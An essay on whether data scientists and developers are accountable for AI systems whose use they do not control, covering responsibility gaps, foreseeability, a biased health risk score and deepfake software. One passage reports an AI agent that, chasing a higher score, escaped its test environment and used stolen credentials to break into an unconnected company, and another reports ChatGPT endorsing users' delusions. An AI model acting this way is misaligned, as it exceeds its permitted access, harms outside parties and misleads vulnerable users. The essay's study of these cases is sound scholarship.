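# Accountability of data scientists and modellers for AI systems whose use they do not control

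## Modellers, developers and deployers, and what it means to be accountable

A statistical or machine-learning model is a mathematical procedure whose adjustable numbers a computer has fitted to data. People build such models to forecast floods, grade loan applications, read medical scans or write text, but they seldom decide how the models are used. A bank, hospital or ministry uses the model, and someone there acts on its output, which may cause harm. Bird, Williamson and Leonelli (2023) begin *On the Meaning of Uncertainty for Ethical AI* by asking whether data scientists, statisticians and modellers should be accountable for the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they develop, and if so how. They call the matter controversial, partly because the systems are so complex and partly because the competing claims that different systems produce are hard to compare.

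Bird and colleagues use "modeller" broadly, for anyone from a data scientist fitting data on a laptop to the developers of AI meant for general use. Questions of accountability need a narrower definition. Here, a modeller is a person who designs, trains, tests or adapts a model, whatever their job title, and a developer is the organisation that builds the model and releases or sells it. A freelance statistician can be both. Usually, though, the modeller has a manager and does only part of the work, while the developer controls the budget and contracts and makes the final decision on release. The law treats a company as a person that can owe duties and pay damages. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, treat institutions as capable of moral duties too, but only in the weak sense that an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of the people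 in it.

### From the data to the decision

When a language model is used to sort job applications, the first party involved is whoever collected the text it was trained on. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) classes such parties as data providers, who supply the raw or processed information on which others train and test their models. A data provider decides what to gather and knows where it came from. It may not know what others will build with the data, and once it has delivered a copy, it can make corrections only in later deliveries.

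The developer's modellers select from that data, decide the model's structure, train it and test it. In our example they are building a general-purpose model, meant to serve many different tasks, most of which other people will choose. They find out where it tends to fail, and they can retrain it or add safeguards, but someone above them usually decides whether a bad test result delays the release. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer does not know how anyone will use the model.

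Next, a firm builds the model into a recruitment product. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, calls such a firm a downstream provider. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on an abstract design for such a product. The software extracts facts from CVs and job descriptions, turns them into lists of numbers that a computer can compare, scores each applicant's fit with the job, and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. The firm does not train the model further. Its modellers decide which facts count, how to score them and what to test, but they cannot look inside the model if its supplier keeps it closed.

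Judging by the checklist that the researchers drew up with the bank, those modellers would have to find out whether a postcode or a gap in employment stands in for a legally protected characteristic, whether the test CVs resemble those of the people who will apply, and what documentation the supplier has provided about how its component transforms the data. Under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, the downstream provider is responsible for the finished system's compliance, but it depends on the developer for much of the technical information it would need to demonstrate this.

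The employer's human resources department is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system for a particular purpose. It picks the vacancies, writes the job descriptions, and can stop using the system at any time. It knows far more about the jobs and applicants than anyone earlier in the chain, but far less about the model. The user is a recruiter, who reads the shortlist and decides whom to hire. Punzi and colleagues leave that final decision to a human. The recruiter can overrule the ranking of anyone on the shortlist, but may never see an applicant ranked four-hundredth.

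Some chains do not end with a human decision. With what Reed and colleagues call agentic AI, the user sets a goal, and the software works out the steps and carries them out without the user's approval.

Reed and colleagues judge that nobody along the chain knows all the risks. Firms tend to withhold what they know about risks for commercial reasons. A supplier may also create a risk without noticing, or a fault may appear only when components from different firms are combined. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar split under the AI Act, where model providers generally have more technical expertise and the firms that build on a model or deploy it understand the setting better. The paper adds that software suppliers have sometimes shifted risk management to end users, which works badly when those users lack practical control.

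A statistician hired by a water company to predict which of its pipes will burst picks the data, knows what the company wants the forecasts for, and can call an engineer who misreads a probability. If the forecasts go wrong, she can refit the model within a month. A team building a general-purpose model has no such client. Each member works on one part, strangers choose the uses, and the modellers never talk to those people about what they will do with the output.

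Bird and colleagues argue that a person who acts on the uncertainty in a model's output is adopting the modeller's uncertainty, and that both people need to understand what the probabilities mean for this to be justifiable. They doubt that any modeller can "own" all the judgements and statements that a complex system produces. Whether a modeller can do so is unclear to them even when one modeller advises one user. More realistically, many modellers advise many users through systems that may contradict each other.

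### The parts of accountability

In political talk, accountability can mean almost any good quality in an institution. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, criticised this and proposed a narrower definition, which several later writers on AI have adopted. An actor, who may be a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify some conduct to a forum, which is whoever receives the account, such as a manager, a court, a parliament or a professional body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, whether formal, like a fine, or informal, like bad publicity. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. By this definition, a developer that publishes a long technical report on its model has been transparent but has not yet accounted to anyone.

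To apply the definition, one must specify who answers, to whom, for what, by what standard, and with what result. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, do this for a bank that uses AI to grant loans. The bank answers to a customer for the algorithm that judged her creditworthiness. She complains that the data were discriminatory, and she can ask for an explanation and may get the decision revised. The bank's modeller, by contrast, answers to a head of department, and perhaps an internal auditor, but not to the customer. The modeller answers for her choice of data and tests, which is a narrower matter than the refusal of the loan, and the standard is the bank's own rules for checking models. She may have to redo the work, or lose her job.

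Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, distinguishes two kinds of accountability, following the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Agent accountability holds between someone who delegates a task and the one who carries it out, on terms they have agreed. Forensic accountability concerns wrongs, which are judged by general moral and legal standards that apply whether or not anyone agreed to them. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which accounts thoroughly to the governments that authorise it but poorly to the people its decisions affect. A modeller can be in the same position, closely supervised at work but not answerable to the people her model has harmed, and the supervision does not address their complaint.

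A forum can also call the organisation as a whole to account, which avoids having to find out who did what, or it can judge each member by his or her own contribution. Bovens gives the example of the frauds at Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The forum might be dealing with the director who ordered secret accounts, the head of finance who condoned them, or a "simple statistician" who only collected and processed data. Holding any one of them to account for the whole affair, merely as a member of the office, would ignore differences that are relevant to guilt.

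For modellers, the hardest part of accountability to specify is the standard by which they should be judged. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, imagines the inquiry after a bridge collapses because a beam failed. The inquiry would ask whether the beam was flawed, the designers specified the wrong dimensions, the contractor installed it badly, or someone let too much weight on to the bridge. Each question concerns a different party, whose actions can be judged against an established norm. Johnson found few such norms for algorithms. Teachers pass some on to students, and others appear in the research literature, but not in a form that the public could use to decide whether a designer had selected data properly or was right to call a model accurate.

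In Bovens's account, the actor and the forum seem to share the belief that the actor owes an explanation. Johnson also objects that an actor could then escape accountability by denying that an explanation was due. She prefers to see such disputes as a sign that a practice of accountability is still forming, since repeated public demands for an explanation can help create the obligation. Her reading seems better in this case, because people dispute whether modellers owe an account, and a modeller's own opinion can hardly settle the matter.

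### Cause, duty, liability and blame

"Responsible" is also ambiguous, and Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, separate four senses of it. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if what she did was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed to bring it about. Many people can meet this test at once, regardless of whose part was largest. Role responsibility means the tasks and the moral or legal duties that come with a position, and a person has it before anything goes wrong. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it, and the tests for it depend on the kind of claim. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is appropriate to blame or praise her for it.

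These can fall to four different parties in a single case. Suppose a modeller at a software firm trains a model to predict which patients will miss an appointment, and the firm sells it to a hospital for deciding whom to phone with a reminder. The modeller tests it carefully for that purpose and warns in the documentation against using it for any other. A year later, a hospital manager who has read the warning uses the scores to double-book appointments. A patient with a high score arrives to find the slot taken, goes home untreated and is harmed as a result.

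The modeller's work is one cause of the harm. The hospital's safety officer had the duty to review new uses, but the manager kept this one from the officer. A court orders the hospital to pay compensation, and the manager is to blame. The software firm still calls in its modeller. She has to explain how the score works and why this patient got a high one, show that her tests were sound, and help change the product so that nobody can connect it to the booking system again. If she refuses, or if her tests were careless, she can expect a reprimand or worse. She is accountable for her part of the work without being liable or to blame for the harm.

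Not everyone would use the word that way. Lechterman reports that some philosophers make responsibility a precondition of accountability, whereas Helen Nissenbaum, in an early study of computing, held that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology has caused without being responsible for it. Novelli and colleagues agree with Nissenbaum, and add that someone may also be morally responsible when nobody in particular is in a position to demand an account. The disagreement matters because, if only the blameworthy have to explain themselves, anything that excuses a modeller from blame also excuses her from explaining.

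Discussions of blame often return to two conditions, knowledge and control. In Porter and colleagues' version, a person is morally responsible for an outcome she caused only if she could in practice have chosen not to cause it, was not acting in ignorance, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, she must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. They apply these conditions to an invented case in which an uncrewed cargo ship loses its connection to the operator on shore just before it hits another vessel. The operator does not meet the control condition, because no signal could reach the ship. The ship's owner, who had let salt build up on the cameras, could have had them cleaned and could probably have foreseen the danger. The makers of the collision-avoidance software trained it on examples instead of writing out a full set of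 instructions, so it is harder to say whether they could have foreseen that it would fail to recognise that vessel from that angle in that weather.

Each condition gives modellers an excuse. A modeller can say that she could not have known, since training produces behaviour that nobody specified. If nobody else involved could have known either, the harm may fall into what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where someone seems to owe an answer but no person meets the conditions for blame. She can also say that she did not decide how the model was used, because her employer sold it and someone working for the customer acted on its output. Others in the chain can say much the same, which is one form of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for what many people brought about.

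The chain makes it harder to meet both conditions at once. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only where the same party has knowledge and control at the same time. In the recruitment example, the modellers who trained the language model know some of its weak points but have no say in who gets an interview. The recruiter does, but quite possibly nobody has told him where the model tends to go wrong.

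## Whether modellers can answer for what they could not foresee

When a trained model does harm, its modeller can often say truthfully that she never expected it. She gave the model no instruction to behave that way, and she could not have spotted the problem by reading through the finished model. Set out in full, her excuse is a short argument:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she could have foreseen it.
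2. Nobody can foresee what a model that has learned from data will do.
3. So modellers are not to blame for the harm their models do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must dispute one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), the standard view is that blame requires some knowledge. The claim about learned behaviour is newer, though the best-known argument for it is more than twenty years old.

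### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from how people divide responsibility for an ordinary machine. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine does not behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias argues that this division does not work for a machine that learns, because nobody can write a manual describing what it will do.

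He traces the loss of control through successive ways of programming. A programmer who writes every line can inspect every line, so any error is hers. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its maker can only run test cases and observe the results. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, may continue while the system is in use, so test results go out of date and errors are part of how it learns. In genetic programming, the computer evolves the program itself, which adds a layer of machine-made code between the maker and the product.

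One of Matthias's examples is a group of lifts that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually settle at the best achievable level, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. He also thinks that society cannot do without such machines, so there will be a growing class of harms for which no one can be held responsible under existing moral and legal ideas.

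Matthias uses "programmer" and "manufacturer" without distinguishing them. But a manufacturer can respond to unpredictability in ways an employed programmer cannot, such as paying for a year of trials, insuring against losses or declining to sell. Even if he is right to excuse the programmer, he would need a separate argument to excuse the manufacturer.

Some critics deny that there is a gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) objects that Matthias demands too much control. A driver with epilepsy who knows she risks a seizure, drives anyway and injures a cyclist during one has no control of the car at that moment, but few people would say she is not responsible. The same reasoning applies to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and to the occupant of a self-driving car. The chapter treats these users as the most obvious culprits, ahead of any designer. It concedes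 that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences, so it argues against lack of control as an excuse but not against ignorance.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, denies the responsibility gap by changing what responsibility requires. In his view, a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did everything right. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver cannot just call it bad luck. He owes the parents an account, though it may be brief. Kiener argues that driverless vehicles put many people in the driver's position, including software engineers and testers, so he sees an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. None of them need be to blame. His view is compatible with the argument from ignorance, but it implies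 that people who are not to blame may still owe an explanation.

Other replies accept part of the gap. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, finds gaps in accountability and in "active responsibility", roughly the duty to prevent harm in advance, but not in blame. *Uncovering the gap* argues that the problem turns into either the problem of many hands or the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group. Some critics, mentioned in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, suspect that the supposed gaps are simply accidents. Matthias allows for accidents, and says that when a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. But calling a harm an accident presupposes that nobody was careless, and with a trained model someone has to examine the training and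 testing to establish that.

Those who accept the gap, even if only for the sake of argument, look for ways to fill it. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether a person could take on responsibility for harm caused by AI just by declaring that she does. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* would allocate responsibility according to who had some control beforehand and who expected to benefit. Under that test, responsibility would usually fall on the company that sells a model before it fell on a salaried modeller. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, accept that a system's autonomy can obscure what people intended or foresaw, and suggest that courts use its observable features, such as its safety design, as evidence of the human choices behind it.

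### Foreseeing an output and foreseeing a kind of harm

Matthias is right that nobody can predict everything a learned model will do. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites an estimate that a full-length prompt to the language model GPT-4 could take about 10^640,000 different forms, which is too many for any testing programme to cover.

People often deserve blame for harms whose details they could not predict. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend is to blame for the crash even though she could not know which car she would meet. Philosophers disagree about how much detail foresight requires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, some, including Michael Zimmerman, hold that the person must foresee the specific consequence, or at least be able to, while others think that foreseeing the general type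 of consequence is enough. The stricter view would nearly always excuse the modeller, but it seems to excuse the reckless driver too, which counts against it.

Hilbert illustrates the difference with a die. Suppose a fair die does damage whenever the same number comes up five times in a row. Its maker cannot predict which throws will do damage, but she chose the number of sides and how to balance them, so she can calculate how often it will happen. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%. That figure fits a face named in advance, say the four, for which the chance in five throws is (1/6)^5, or 1 in 7,776. If any face counts, as his description implies, the chance is six times as high, at 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%.

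If people throw the die in 10,000 separate series of five, the chance that no series consists entirely of fours is (1 − 1/7,776)^10,000, or about 28%, so there is a 72% chance that at least one does. If five of any face count, the chance of at least one damaging series is 99.96%, and the maker should expect about eight. A company that sells thousands of dice can therefore be almost certain of a result that would astonish the owner of one.

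Different people usually know the two numbers in that calculation. A modeller can estimate how often her model fails per use, but the number of uses depends on sales, which her employer knows more about. A failure rate of 1 in 7,776 gives a 1.3% chance of any harm over a hundred uses, and about 129 harmful cases over a million. If she reports the rate and the company knows the scale, the company has the information to foresee the harm, even if no employee has multiplied the two numbers.

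Matthias dismisses this kind of foresight in a footnote. If 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, he writes, that is no guarantee against errors, and so it does not help with the question of responsibility. But foresight does not require a guarantee. A surgeon who knows that one patient in fifty will bleed badly cannot call the bleeding unforeseeable when it happens, although she may well be blameless if the patient accepted the risk and she operated with care. Matthias also weakens his case when he insists that errors are unavoidable while a system learns by trial and error, because whoever installs such lifts then knows that some passengers will wait too long. In another footnote he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without properly advertising the dangers.

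Knowing a model's failure rate does not always amount to foreseeing a harm. A modeller cannot tell from an accuracy of 97% whether the other 3% are late lifts or missed tumours. She needs to know what kind of failure she is counting and whether using the model makes it more likely. Most of the philosophers discussed on this point in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy require foresight of an increased risk, since merely knowing that something has some probability gives nobody a reason to take precautions.

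Hilbert uses OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of the people active on ChatGPT in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT harmed any of them, but OpenAI cannot claim to be unaware of them, so it has reason to find out how the model responds to such people. Hilbert cites a finding that users who endorsed delusions in 15% of their messages got replies from ChatGPT that endorsed delusions 30% of the time.

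Modellers who clearly foresee an error are not necessarily to blame for it. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images where no experienced pathologist is available. Its makers tuned it to miss fewer cancers, which meant more false alarms. He concludes that the programmer cannot justly be held responsible for a false alarm if the program's limits are clear beforehand. That seems right as a judgement about blame, because the programmer knew there would be false alarms and had a good reason to accept them.

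A harder problem is how broad the category of harm should be. Every modeller knows that her model will sometimes do something bad. If that counted as foresight, every harm would be foreseeable and the requirement of foresight would be empty. If the category included every detail, she would have to predict the particular output. A sensible middle is a category narrow enough that a careful modeller knows what to test for or guard against. Matthias imagines a robot dog that discovers that galloping saves its battery and then collides with a small child. It is enough to know that a moving robot may hit a child at home, even if nobody predicted the galloping, because that risk is already a reason to limit the robot's speed.

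Even a harm whose details nobody could have predicted can fall within a category that broad. In one of Hilbert's cases, people testing an AI agent's hacking ability switched off its safety controls. In pursuit of a higher score, the agent broke out of its test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of an unconnected company. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of its actions over four and a half days. Nobody could have named the company in advance, but chasing a score by unwanted means is familiar enough to have a name, reward hacking, and people who switch off the safety controls have more reason than most to expect it.

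Hilbert holds that the chain of human intentions behind a model's output would break only if a machine could rewrite its own goals so completely that none came from people. This is a claim about where outputs come from, and tracing a harm to someone's choice does not show that she had any reason to expect a harm of that kind. Some kinds of harm therefore probably remain unforeseeable, and for those, being unable to foresee the harm is a good excuse.

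Once someone has published an account of a new kind of failure, modellers who start work afterwards cannot say that nobody could have foreseen it. Whether a harm is foreseeable also depends on a person's expertise. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, remarks that the presence of fake news on social media may have been much more obvious in advance to activists or journalism scholars than to programmers or product managers. Nobody would expect a programmer to have a journalism scholar's training, but her employer could have consulted such a scholar. A company may therefore be able to foresee a harm that its modellers could not.

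### Whether blame needs foresight

The claim that blame requires foresight is disputed. On the strictest view, people are responsible only for consequences they actually foresaw. Others also hold them responsible for consequences they could reasonably have foreseen. The modeller's argument has to rest on this weaker requirement, since otherwise she could escape blame by not thinking about the matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pilot who skips part of the pre-flight checklist without consciously thinking of a crash. She may still be to blame for a crash if, had someone asked her, she would have named the risk of one as a reason not to rush.

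Ignorance can also be a person's own fault, as when a modeller skips the test that would have revealed a failure. But suppose nobody in her team ran such tests and it never occurred to her that she should. Some philosophers would excuse her because she never knew she was doing wrong, but James Montmarquet would blame her for taking too little care over what she believed. His view fits technical work better, because under the other view the modellers who thought least about their tests would have the best excuse.

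Bird and colleagues argue that accountability follows from having been a key contributor to the system. Nobody can fully anticipate the consequences of a technical innovation, so responsible practice cannot require full foresight. They ask modellers to reflect on their influence on the system, and to be as open as possible about that influence and about what remains uncertain when other people use it. In their own statistical method, modellers commit to judgements before seeing the outputs, so that they cannot adjust those judgements with hindsight. They accept that how much a modeller answers for will vary with the institution and the type of system.

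One objection to Bird and colleagues' argument is that contributing to a harm is not enough for blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the hypothetical case of a laboratory scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of poison, killing many of her colleagues. She contributed directly to the deaths, but she is not morally responsible for them. The objection holds for blame, but investigators could still ask how she was carrying the tube and whether it had to be glass, and she would have to answer even though she had not foreseen the fly. Bird and colleagues have therefore given a good reason for modellers to explain themselves, but they have not refuted the claim that blame needs foresight. Their argument also weakens as teams grow, since it is hard to call someone who cleaned one of forty datasets a key contributor.

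The business ethicist Kirsten Martin accepts in *Designing Ethical Algorithms* (2019) that a lack of intention can excuse a mistake, but not the failure to provide any way of finding and correcting mistakes, because people decide whether to provide one. She imagines a factory machine that glues a shipping label on to each finished product and sends it off before anyone can check it for flaws. Whoever designed the machine has taken over the inspector's job. In the same way, she argues, a firm that builds an inscrutable and autonomous algorithm may be voluntarily taking on accountability for the algorithm's part in the decision. Martin (2018), in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms*, also argues that if an algorithm's design prevents other people from taking responsibility within a decision, its designer should be accountable for the ethical implications of its use.

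Kiener observes that the best-performing systems, such as deep neural networks, tend to be the hardest to control and understand. Suppose a modeller can look for tumours with either a short list of rules that any doctor can follow or a neural network that misses half as many. If choosing the network makes her more accountable, and accountability brings a risk of punishment, she has a reason to choose the rules. If she does, some patients will die of tumours that the network would have found.

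Martin's argument holds if it is about the lack of checks rather than the difficulty of the mathematics. A hospital can have a radiologist reread a sample of the scans that the network cleared, and can follow up the patients to find any cases it missed. Nobody has to understand the network's inner workings to do this. The extra accountability would then apply to designs that do not allow such checks. When the network errs, it may still be hard to say why, and so hard to correct the fault.

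Martin writes mostly about firms, although she sometimes uses "developer" for individual professionals too. A modeller whose manager ruled out monitoring has not voluntarily taken on accountability in the way that a firm does when it chooses to sell an unmonitored product.

Kroll doubts that the people behind a system need be so ignorant. A system may be opaque to the people it affects, but its builders had some purpose in mind and decided that it was fit for that purpose. They must have had reasons, which other people can examine along with the requirements, the rejected alternatives and the test results. He writes that arguing that a system's effects are unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". He compares this with medicine, where perfect foresight is impossible but practitioners still face punishment when they fall below the standard of care. He thinks it is malpractice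 when people apply machine learning to data without considering what the results should capture, and bad outcomes follow.

Kroll concedes that not every system is easy to analyse, that mathematics limits how far any software can be analysed, and that an audit is not guaranteed to uncover how a system works, but he answers that people can design systems to support examination. This is more convincing for a credit-scoring model than for a general-purpose one. A developer that sells a language model for almost any use has no single purpose against which to judge its fitness, and the firm that later picks the purpose took no part in the design. The medical comparison is also weak as long as modellers have so few agreed norms, as Johnson found they do. Where inscrutability is a choice, the modeller may not have made it. Kroll usually attributes it to a system's "controllers", who may be the people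 who refused the modeller time to document and test.

### A risk score that predicted cost instead of need

US hospitals and insurers use risk scores to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. According to Hilbert, such tools affect roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital. The model behind it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost seemed a reasonable stand-in for medical need, since sick people need more care and care costs money. It was also easy to measure from billing records.

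The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients and found that Black patients were sicker at the same score. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because they had poorer access to care. The model accurately reproduced this difference in spending, so it ranked sick Black patients too low. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the hospital put forward automatically. The researchers calculated that this share would have been 46.5% without the disparity.

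Although its modellers could not have known which patients would miss out, they could have known that cost reflects need only if equally sick people receive equal care. Researchers had been documenting for decades that this is not the case in the United States. Kroll and many social scientists use the term "construct validity" for whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. A modeller can ask whether a measure does so before training a model, and can answer without insight into the model's inner workings.

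An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the model predicted cost well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Comparing the number of chronic conditions in Black and White patients with the same score did reveal it, as did training models to predict different targets. When the researchers trained a new model to predict total cost, 14.1% of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when they trained one to predict the number of active chronic conditions.

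The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed them on its own data for about 3.7 million patients, so it evidently had what it needed to run the test. Together they tried a target that combined health with cost, which removed 84% of the excess in chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score.

Ignorance is a poor excuse here for the company, which could have foreseen the kind of harm and measured it with data it already held. An individual modeller's accountability depends on who chose the target. Bird and colleagues point out that whatever score a modeller optimises contains a value judgement, and if she chose cost because it was the cleanest column in the data, she is accountable for that judgement. If her manager chose it because customers were paying for forecasts of spending, she is accountable for lesser failings, such as not comparing the scores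 with patients' health, or noticing the disparity and keeping quiet.

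## Whether modellers can answer for uses they do not control

A modeller may foresee a harm and still be unable to prevent it. By the time someone misuses her model, it may be running on another organisation's computers for a purpose nobody told her about. She can then say the harm was someone else's doing. Modellers make this claim in several forms, some of which excuse more than others.

### Excuses from a deepfake project

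Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, collected such excuses from members of a project that makes software for deepfakes, videos in which one person's likeness replaces another's. The project is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change its code, and no company owns it. The researchers chose it because its leaders had publicly stated that they would not support non-consensual, illegal or unethical uses.

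One of the researchers interviewed eleven people, mostly for about an hour each. Some wrote or tested the code, some moderated the project's forums, and others used the software as a hobby or for a living. All were men, with a median of seven years' experience in programming and two in AI. Because the sample is small and the project's leaders helped word the invitation, the study cannot show how common each excuse is, but it does show how people reason when they have thought about misuse and disapprove of it. The participants had good reason to think about misuse, since a 2019 survey cited in the study found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography.

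One contributor compared the project to a maker of paint and canvas, whom nobody blames for an offensive picture, and others mentioned Photoshop. If software were only a tool like these, its design would not affect how people used it, and designers would not have to answer for their design choices. Several interviewees, however, thought the design of their own software did affect its use. One said that people who want pornography have little interest in how the program works, so built-in restrictions would stop many of them, though not skilled programmers. Others thought the program's difficulty kept bad actors away. Meanwhile, the leaders were working to make the program easier to use and its results more realistic.

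The tool excuse appeals to companies as well. Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022) observes that firms' ethical guidelines focus on how they build software, since rules about its use would limit whom they could sell to. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes interviews with 27 AI practitioners, which found that the division of work between organisations made it easy to disown later uses.

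A user's free choice to do harm does not by itself excuse the modeller. Someone who makes a pornographic video of a neighbour deserves blame for it, but that does not reduce the blame anyone else deserves. A pharmacist who sells poison to a man who has said he will give it to his wife is to blame as well as the husband. Courts have their own rules on when a later person's act relieves an earlier person of liability, but morally a great deal depends on what the earlier person knew.

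One of the project's leaders received a report when the software crashed, and he sometimes learned from these reports that people were making pornography. He tried not to read that part, because he wanted the reports for improving the software and thought he could not stop people anyway. Yet the project had banned users who asked for help with such videos, so he had at least one sanction available. He conceded that someone could argue for also banning the users identified in crash reports.

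The excuse also depends on somebody having chosen the harm. Widder and colleagues distinguish harms caused by faults in the code, data or algorithm from harms caused by the use itself, though they treat the two as ends of a continuum. The hospital that used a cost-predicting risk score was using the product for its intended purpose, and it passed over sick Black patients because of a fault in the model, not by choice. In such a case the modeller cannot blame a wrongdoer further down the chain.

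Many interviewees believed that deepfakes would spread whatever they did. The original face-swapping code was already in wide circulation, and rival programs existed. When discussing a probable attempt to influence an election with the project's software, one leader said that the people responsible would otherwise have used another program. If so, his quitting would not have protected the election. But he still helped to make the program they used, and the existence of alternatives does not excuse that.

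After employees protested, Google declined to renew a contract to supply AI that could improve the targeting of drone strikes. The programme, Project Maven, continued without Google, and the software company Palantir now supplies its main system. As the deepfake developers would have predicted, the protests did not stop the work, but Google does not have to answer for what Maven has done since. Even if refusal only delays a technology, as some interviewees said it would, the delay spares people whom users would have harmed in the meantime.

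The remaining excuse is that the project's licence, the GNU General Public License, forbids restrictions on use. It lets anyone run the program for any purpose and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same terms. One leader complained that the licence left the project unable to do anything about how people used the software, but he had helped to choose it. Changing it now would require the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. A programmer who joined recently therefore has a better excuse than he does, because the newcomer had no part in choosing the licence and cannot easily change it.

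Some licences restrict how software may be used. LeadDev's *From open source to ethical source* (2020) describes the Hippocratic License, which appeared in 2019. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GNU licence, opposes even a ban on using software for torture. According to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), it doubts that anyone could enforce such a ban. It also fears that if one author prohibited meat production and another prohibited war, nobody could comply with all the terms, and people would turn to proprietary software. This is a good argument against filling licences with moral rules, but if the author of a dangerous program cannot restrict its use after publishing it, she has more reason to consider beforehand whether to publish it at all.

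The licence also allowed the leaders to add a pornography filter or a watermark. They decided against it because anyone could remove such features from the code, and one leader feared that users would move to an unmoderated copy of the project. He may have been right, but the project never tried either feature. A filter that an expert can remove would still stop everyone who lacks the skill to remove it.

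### When responsibility passes back up the chain

Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2019), in *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software*, also use the example of the paint-maker. They would not hold it responsible for a racist sign painted with its paint. But they might hold it responsible for large-scale graffiti if one of its spray paints proved especially good for that and it did nothing to discourage the use. They devised a method for telling such cases apart, which they later called the Software Responsibility Attribution System. They ask about "developers", meaning the individuals who write software.

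The method works backwards from the harm. In one of their cases, Facebook built an interface that gave outside firms access to data about its users, and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used it in an effort to influence an election. The steps are as follows:

1. Identify the people whose actions led directly to the harm, and the things they started from. These people worked at Cambridge Analytica, and one of the things they started from was Facebook's interface.
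2. Pass responsibility for the harm back to those people.
3. Decide whether to stop there. In the fixed history model, the interface is simply a given, and no responsibility reaches the people who made it. In the chained history model, the interface is the product of an earlier group's decisions, and responsibility passes back to the people at Facebook who designed it and managed the work.

The third step depends on five features of the software. Wolf and colleagues favour the fixed model for software that is close to the hardware, such as the code that runs a touch screen, and for software that serves many purposes. They favour the chained model for software that is risky, handles sensitive data or has one special purpose. The fifth feature is how much the author controls or knows about future users, and more of either strengthens the case for the fixed model. They want people to weigh the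 features together instead of counting them. They chose the chained model for Facebook because the data were sensitive and the company knew too little about its customer.

In *When AI Moves Downstream*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf give a clear example of each model. The first is a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. Its author has little responsibility for what other people's programs do, so the fixed model applies. The second is software that compares a tiny DNA sample of unknown origin with a set of known samples and reports how likely a match is. The data are sensitive and the purpose is narrow, so the chained model applies, and the software's developers share responsibility for its later uses. In both examples they assume that the software works well, since careless work is a failing under either model.

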